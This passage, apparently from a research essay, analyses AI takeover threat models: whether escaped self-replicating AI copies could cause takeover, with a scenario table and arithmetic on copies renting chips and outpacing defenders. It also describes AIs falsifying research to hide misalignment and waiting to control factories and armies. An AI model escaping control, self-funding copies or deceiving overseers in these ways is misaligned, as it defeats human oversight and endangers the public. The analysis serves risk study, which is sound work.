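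Vermeer's team thought that in every case the AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win people's help while hiding its plans, and the ability to carry on without people. Replicators on rented or hijacked chips might manage some of the persuasion and concealment, but they would not control the physical systems or be able to carry on without people. Nothing in the 2026 incidents suggests that models want to cause extinction.

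Takeover doesn't require extinction, though, so the study can't rule it out. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for important physical work. Human dictators depend on millions of farmers and engineers, and they stay in power because soldiers and police obey them. An AI would need the same obedience from people or armed machines, and a replicator that sends phishing messages from television boxes has no obvious way to get it.

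### When replication causes takeover and when it only helps

One way to test whether replication caused a takeover is to ask whether the takeover would still have happened if every escaped copy had been deleted. The table applies this test to five situations.

| Main source of the AI's power | What escaped copies add | Would deleting them prevent takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence developed inside a company | Backups and a place to work unobserved | Probably not |
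| Many cooperating AIs in companies and armies | Money, and contact between AIs at rival companies | Probably not |
| A society weakened by war or disease | Attackers that multiply while defenders are busy | Possibly |
| Plenty of chips and very few other AIs | The whole attacking force | Yes |
| A race that people start out of fear of escaped AIs | The reason for the race | Possibly |

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), Greenblatt and the host debate whether human-level AI could lead within about a year to tens of billions of AIs that are far better than human experts in every field. The host has long been skeptical, partly because he expects shortages of computing power. If this happened, it would happen where the chips are, and a few thousand escaped copies elsewhere would add little. They would matter mostly as backups, because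 people who shut down the company's data centers would still have to find them.

AIs cooperating inside institutions might not need escaped copies to take over. Greenblatt thinks the most plausible takeover may be one in which people hand over everything the AIs need. In that scenario, the AIs do excellent work, falsify the research that would expose them, and wait to act until they run the factories and the armies. Ajeya Cotra has described a stage beyond self-sufficiency, when every country relies on a fully automated military. She thinks it would then be "trivial" for AI systems to take over if they wanted to.

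In a weakened society, replicators could make a temporary disaster permanent. A replicator population that doubles every five days dies out if defenders clean up at the quarantine rate of 0.18 a day. If a war or an epidemic halved that rate, the population would settle at about 35% of the machines available to it. Defenders could reverse most of that growth once society recovered, unless the replicators had meanwhile gained something lasting, such as a government's protection.

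The case for replication as a cause of takeover is strongest in a world that limits AI. Karnofsky considers a world where people deliberately keep human-level AI to a tiny share of computing power, which he describes, in Shulman's phrase, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could hack some servers, recruit a few people and start renting chips. Few other AIs would compete with it for work or help catch it. If one copy earned $50 an hour on an H100 that rents for $2.95 an hour, it could save the first week's rent for another copy in less than 11 hours. At that rate, the population of copies could grow from a nuisance to a major power within weeks, though this growth would last only until it ran short of customers or chips.

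That calculation holds only if a lone AI could find so much well-paid work without attracting attention, and if anyone could still rent thousands of chips. Chip controls would deny escaped models most of that hardware, so the danger is greatest if governments restrict models but leave the hardware market open.

Escaped copies could also lead to a takeover by a different AI. The researcher in the online debate imagined a model that escapes and starts preparing to build much stronger AI. In this scenario, the world finds out and panics. The developer doesn't understand why the model was misaligned and still depends on the same model for most of its research. To stay ahead, people rush to build a more capable successor, using AIs they already distrust. The escaped model might gain little from this, but the successor could be misaligned and far more powerful.

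Nobody would have to race against an escaped model unless it were a believable competitor. A model with 40 H100s wouldn't be one, because it could never train a frontier model in time. With 30,000 it might need less than three years, and a government that didn't know how many chips the model had might act without waiting to find out.
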